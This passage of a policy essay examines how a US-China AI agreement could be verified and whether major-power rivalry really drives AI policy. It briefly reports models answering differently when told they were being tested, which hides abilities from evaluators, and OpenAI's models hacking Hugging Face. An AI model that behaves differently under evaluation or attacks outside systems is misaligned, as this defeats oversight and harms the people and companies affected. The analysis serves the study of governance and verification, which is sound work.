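| Chips | Sales records, visits, location software | Partly available | Smuggled or unrecorded chips |
| Large training runs | Logs, sensors, repeating parts of the run | Parts tested in research | Runs split between sites |
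| Software on a chip | Signed reports from the chip itself | On sale for commercial use | The owner can tamper with the hardware |
| Limits enforced by chips | New hardware that blocks forbidden uses | Probably years away | Existing chips lack it |
| A model's abilities | Tests by outsiders | In use where developers cooperate | Hidden abilities and later retraining |
| Absence of secret sites | Intelligence, chip accounts, informants | Partial | Nobody can search everywhere |

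Large training runs are the most promising target for monitoring because they need so much hardware. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 58 days on 50,000 H200-class chips running at 40% of their top speed. The chips, cooling and other equipment would use about 70 megawatts, enough for more than 50,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a building that size and its cooling equipment without anyone's permission.

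Inspectors would find it harder to count chips than to find buildings. If a country has five million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them, the missing 1% is 50,000 chips, enough for the whole training run. The country could divide them among 50 sites of 1,000 chips, each using about 1.4 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories. Training across distant sites is slower and more complicated, but a state that expected a decisive advantage might accept the delay.

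Better algorithms would also make a fixed limit on compute less useful. If the number of operations needed to produce the same model halved each year, a run that took 50,000 chips today would take about 6,000 after three years. An agreement would have to lower its threshold regularly, which would bring more ordinary research under inspection.

To check a training run directly, inspectors could ask the developer to save copies of the model at regular intervals. They would then repeat randomly chosen stretches of it to see whether they got the same results. If the developer had falsified 10% of the record, checking 30 stretches would reveal it about 96% of the time. This works only for runs that the developer declares. Inspectors who visited every 90 days could miss a secret 58-day run, so monitoring would have to be nearly continuous.

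Software is hard to inspect from a distance. Some Nvidia chips can produce a signed report of what software they are running. This helps a customer who rents the chips from a cloud company, but a state that owns the chips can open them up. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could defeat similar protections on Intel and AMD processors and forge the reports. A treaty would need stronger hardware, seals that show tampering, or devices that both countries had built and examined.

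Patell and Guest also discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would let chips enforce agreed limits themselves, but the technology may take several more years to develop. Governments would then need to replace or account for all the older chips. Location software is closer to use. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built an optional version, which could help find diverted chips but would not reveal what they were training.

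Showing that a model cannot do something is hardest. A tester who fails to make it design a cyberweapon may have asked badly. Chupilkin found that models answered questions about war differently when told they were being tested. A developer could also retrain the model after the inspectors left. Tests can therefore give good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

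### Checking without giving away secrets

Inspection could expose the secrets that each side most wants to protect. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart. That access could reveal a company's methods or a weakness in a military system. Inspecting nuclear power plants carries less of this risk because a reactor reveals little about a country's military forces.

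A possible compromise is to check secret training records by machine and reveal very little to the inspectors. The two governments could build a closed computing centre together, check its equipment and forbid any connection to the outside. The developer would bring its training records there, the centre would rerun selected parts of the training, and the inspectors would receive only "match" or "no match". Cryptographic proofs could in principle do the same without moving the data, but they require far too much computation for the largest models. A closed centre is more practical, although each side would worry that the other had hidden something in the hardware.

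To avoid inspecting general AI models, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from other AI, perhaps by requiring separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts. The scheme would make ordinary weapons easier to count, but a state seeking a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to leave its most important project unmarked.

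Human sources could fill some of the gaps. A secret training run large enough to matter needs engineers, builders and electricity suppliers, any of whom might talk. An agreement could protect people who report violations and let inspectors interview staff in private. These measures would probably work better in the United States, where researchers change jobs often and speak to journalists, than in China. Beijing might therefore get more information than it gave, which would make the agreement hard to defend in Washington.

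In the illustration, the weaker state waits whenever it puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 30% or less, whatever it thinks of the leader. Verification therefore doesn't have to show that the leader has good intentions. If a decisive advantage would still require a great deal of compute, checks on large training runs could keep the weaker state's estimate below that level even if they missed small projects. This would be easier than proving that no dangerous model exists.

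The two governments have not agreed to any inspections of this kind, and the incident channel they promised in September would carry only warnings. They could begin by exchanging lists of data centres that use more than 50 megawatts and comparing them with satellite images. Neither side would have to let in inspectors or reveal a model, and if a large building were missing from one side's list, the other could ask about it.

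## Is major-power rivalry really what drives AI diplomacy and security strategy?

The United States and China compete over chips, court the same partners and prepare for war with each other, but rivalry may not explain everything they do about AI. A government might also relax a chip rule to help a manufacturer, or open a hotline because an accident alarmed its officials. To tell these causes apart, one has to identify actions that a government would take for one of these reasons but not for the others.

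| If the main driver were | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | Limits aimed at the rival that last even when companies lose money or the government changes |
| Company interests | Policies that well-connected firms asked for, even when these help the rival |
| Domestic politics | Changes after elections, and similar laws in countries that are not in the contest |
| Trade | Limits that tighten and loosen with disputes over tariffs and minerals |
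| Alarm at incidents | Talks or rules soon after a frightening failure or a leap in ability |

AI policies usually have several causes, and officials have reasons to name the most respectable one, so the timing of a policy change is a better guide to its cause than their explanations. Major-power rivalry has been intense since at least the tariff war of 2018, so by itself it cannot explain why a policy changed in a particular month. It can still explain why officials never considered some of the alternatives.

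### Three decisions

Rivalry alone makes it hard to explain the January 2026 rule that allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, because chips were America's biggest advantage and China's biggest shortage. Company interests explain it better. Nvidia had called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. But company interests don't readily explain why the government takes a quarter of the revenue or why the rule still keeps stronger chips from China. Trade may have mattered too. Trump announced the sales less than six weeks after agreeing to a truce with Xi, and Zhang (2026) expected chips and AI models to be among the most important subjects of negotiation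 at the Beijing summit in May.

Officials' beliefs about AI may explain the change better than any of these. Transformer reports that the Biden administration's chip controls came partly from a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. By 2025 several of Trump's advisers had rejected that premise, including Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Denying a rival chips makes sense if AGI is close, but if it is far off, selling American chips everywhere may bring more influence. Both administrations wanted to beat China, but they expected different things from AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes from the looser controls that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Washington's policy has indeed been mixed, since its November 2026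 rule on rented chips tightened controls.

The incident channel that the two governments promised in September 2026 is most consistent with alarm about AI. Anthropic's Mythos model had worried both governments in the spring, and Roytburg reports that OpenAI's models hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face over the summer. Companies seem to have had less influence. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system on 23 September, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already met Chinese officials about AI in New York. Amodei also wanted a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and a way to verify such promises, and the governments adopted neither.

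The channel does not appear to have been exchanged for a trade concession either. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests, and Washington tightened them two months later. The role of domestic politics is harder to judge. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). If he had wanted the channel mainly to please voters, he probably would have advertised it, although the White House did announce it a day later. Rivalry explains why the two governments needed a formal channel, since American officials can warn an ally such as Britain with a phone call.

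Rivalry explains much less about laws that governments make mainly for domestic reasons. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Opponents warned on a website financed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

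A year later Newsom signed a milder law, after a panel of experts reported. Helen Toner called this "a crazy turnaround" in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. The lighter burden on companies probably explains why California became more willing to regulate. Fear of China cannot explain it, because DeepSeek's release of R1 had made Chinese AI look more formidable in 2025 than in 2024.

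The race argument also failed in the US Senate. In 2025 the leader of a technology trade group defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as "important in the race against China" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

The EU's AI Act has even less to do with the rivalry between the US and China. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and the main US controls on chip exports. It builds on the EU's product safety laws and exempts systems that serve only military purposes. Competition became a factor later, when the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems, partly to help European companies. But those companies compete with American firms at least as much as with Chinese ones, so the proposal is better evidence of commercial pressure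 than of major-power rivalry.

### Who gains from the story of a race?

Some critics argue that the AI race is partly an invention. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote in a 2021 article for the Texas National Security Review that "there is no AI arms race", although he warned that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on safety. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget and that armed forces are competing to adopt the technology successfully.

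A small share of the budget does not rule out an arms race, because the term usually refers to how fast rivals build up in response to each other. Transformer gives the Pentagon's AI budget request as roughly $800 million for 2021 and $1.8 billion for 2024, or growth of about 31% a year. Most AI spending is private, so it does not appear in defence budgets.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, makes a broader criticism in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argues that the idea of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American, and that many people who warn about China stand to gain from doing so.

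Transformer's article, which draws on a paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, collects examples of companies using the story:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on innovations such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.
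- OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

A company that wants subsidies would warn about China whether or not China was racing, so its warnings are weak evidence of a race, though they may still be true. The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also financed CSET and RAND, two of the institutions the article credits with shaping Biden's policy.

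Companies also disagree about what winning would require. Anthropic cites competition with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia cites it to argue for looser ones, so this argument cannot have settled chip policy by itself. It is probably more effective against domestic regulation, where more of the industry wants the same thing. Companies do not always stick to the argument even there. Altman told the Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no one can safely drop out of the race.

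### What do China's leaders want from AI?

China's published plans suggest that its leaders have priorities other than building AGI first. The strongest version of the race story depends on that being their goal. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits China only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the commitment may be weaker than it sounds in English.

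Beijing's actions are better evidence than its public plans, because a government that was secretly racing might publish the same plans. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably need. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The strongest evidence is that Chinese customs was still blocking H200 chips in September 2026. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the winner would dominate, would have had a strong reason to let them in.

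Some of this restraint may come from necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to rely entirely on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. The developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. If a shortage of chips is holding China back, its aims could change once Chinese factories make enough of them.

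Some evidence does suggest that China wants to build AGI first. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China plan to invest 1 trillion yuan and a Reuters report that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures show that Beijing considers AI strategically important, but they would make as much sense for a country that wanted to use AI widely as for one that wanted AGI first.

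Toner's observations suggest that Chinese experts disagree among themselves. She was in Shanghai for the 2025 World AI Conference, and recalls a private discussion whose Chinese organisers were divided over whether to concentrate on superintelligence or include wider questions of development. She thinks the two countries have no dialogue on avoiding a race to superintelligence because people do not agree on what the problem is. One discussion is weak evidence of what Xi and his closest advisers believe. But if Beijing had already made AGI a national goal, Chinese specialists might be less uncertain about whether to focus on it.

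China's leaders seem to be pursuing wide economic use of AI while keeping the option of pursuing AGI. The evidence is much better for what they have announced and built than for what they would do after a breakthrough.

### The case that the competition is real

A country can compete for power without trying to build AGI. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, describes AI as a general-purpose technology and the rivalry as a contest for industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. Its paper, NIPP (2026), argues that Beijing knows it is behind in models and hardware, and so would gain if everyone else slowed down while China sped up.

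Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but gives a historical reason to worry. In 1790 China produced roughly a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter, according to an excerpt from his article published by CNAS (2021). By 1900 Europe's share was 62% and China's 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Europe did not need one decisive invention for this. If AI shifts power in a similar way, China's plan to spread it through the economy could threaten American power more than a failed attempt at AGI would.

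This is a good argument against the view that wide economic use is harmless. However, the European example took more than a century, so it supports patient investment in factories and skills better than skipping a few months of safety tests. NIPP's warning is mainly an objection to one-sided restraint. An agreement that slowed both countries equally, and that each could verify, would not obviously make the United States lose its lead.

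The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that any lead would last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. On this view, racing ahead helps the other side catch up. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in *Foreign Affairs*, likewise argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology.

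Knowledge does not always spread so fast. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, where success depends on factories and experience. They expect diminishing returns to prevent AI that improves itself from giving any country a permanent lead. This is the least secure part of their argument, because AI already has a crucial role in AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and nobody knows how quickly the returns would diminish. If self-improvement did turn a small lead into a lasting one, a country could in effect win the race after all.

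A government that dismissed a real Chinese attempt at AGI might have little time to respond, while one that wrongly assumed an attempt was underway might provoke one. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but warns against a strategy that treats it as a single decisive race to AGI. This view seems the most defensible because it doesn't depend on knowing how the technology will develop.

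### What studies of texts and opinion show

Most of the evidence so far comes from individual decisions and quotations. Systematic studies are less common, and most describe what people write or believe without testing what caused it.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) analyses more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and identifies areas of overlap that could become subjects for talks. Rivals can therefore share concerns about AI, though overlap in documents does not show that either government would accept limits. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares official texts from the EU, the United States and China by counting and classifying what they mention. It finds that the American texts strongly emphasise national security and technological competition. This fits the rivalry explanation, but officials may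 also use such language to win support for policies they want for other reasons.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how people use the language of major-power rivalry in Congress. It covers six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. Most participants represented the technology industry, and some of their arguments cast alternative ways of governing AI as anti-American. The study shows which arguments senators heard, but it cannot show whether those arguments changed any senator's vote.

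Two polls of Americans on US leadership in AI give different impressions mostly because they group answers differently. In a RAND survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, which RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) calls a "resounding yes". Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that only 43% considered it extremely or very important, but another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%.

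Support for leading in AI is weaker when it requires trade-offs. Most voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Jones (2026) reports a similar result in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, but that poll was done for a campaign by artists' organisations that wants stronger copyright rules. These results count against the idea that American leaders talk about a race because voters demand one.

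Voters may also misjudge who is ahead. Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, although American companies have the strongest models. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership, and concluded that this worry comes from attitudes to China in general.

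Evidence from China is more limited. A survey of students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation, found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and about 61% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. These students do not make policy, though some may later hold power.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules for AI to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Rivalry could explain this pattern, but so could the simpler fact that a country with a large AI industry needs less foreign help to regulate it.

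Only a randomised experiment can show directly whether race language changes opinions. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in 2018 with about 2,000 American adults. One group read an argument for staying ahead of China, another read a warning from Elon Musk about catastrophic war, and a third read a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. A control group read none of these. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

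The messages had little effect, except that Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Hawking's similar warning had no clear effect. The experiment tested three messages on two questions, giving six comparisons. If none of the messages worked and the comparisons were independent, the usual 5% significance threshold would still produce at least one apparent effect about 26% of the time, so the result for Musk's warning needs to be replicated.

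The design also leaves the main question open. Every participant, including those in the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore tested how further arguments affect people who have already heard about a race. A better test would describe the same safety law to two groups and mention China to only one.

### When AI changes the rivalry

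The rivalry existed before most politicians paid attention to AI. Toner recalls that around 2017, AI researchers would explain why their field was not in a race, while American security officials were already preparing for competition with China in general. "The competition was never about AI", she says. She now sees American AI companies using that competition to justify a range of demands, from faster permits for data centres to lighter regulation, and is unsure what will happen if the argument stops persuading people.

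Advances in AI can also intensify the rivalry. DeepSeek's R1 led to new calls for deregulation in Washington, and Sacks said it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's AI order. But R1 came out the same day Trump revoked the order, so it justified the decision afterward rather than causing it. Rhodium Group describes a longer cycle in which American controls lead China to look for leverage, possibly even over Taiwan, and China's response leads to harsher controls. Alarm about Mythos, by contrast, helped bring the two governments back to talks. The same kind of advance can therefore push rivals apart or together, perhaps depending on whether leaders see it mainly as the other side's weapon or as a danger to both.

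Talk of a race may have effects similar to those of a real one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Some Chinese safety advocates already find their work harder. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, reports that a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained about the opening of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites scholars who think competition has also influenced Chinese regulation, including Angela Huyue Zhang, who describes Beijing's approach as strategically lenient.

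The evidence so far comes from individual cases, and China's caution about AGI suggests that the story has not yet become self-fulfilling. If Beijing began pooling its chips for one large project, it would be hard to tell whether Chinese leaders were reacting to American talk or to what the newest models could do.
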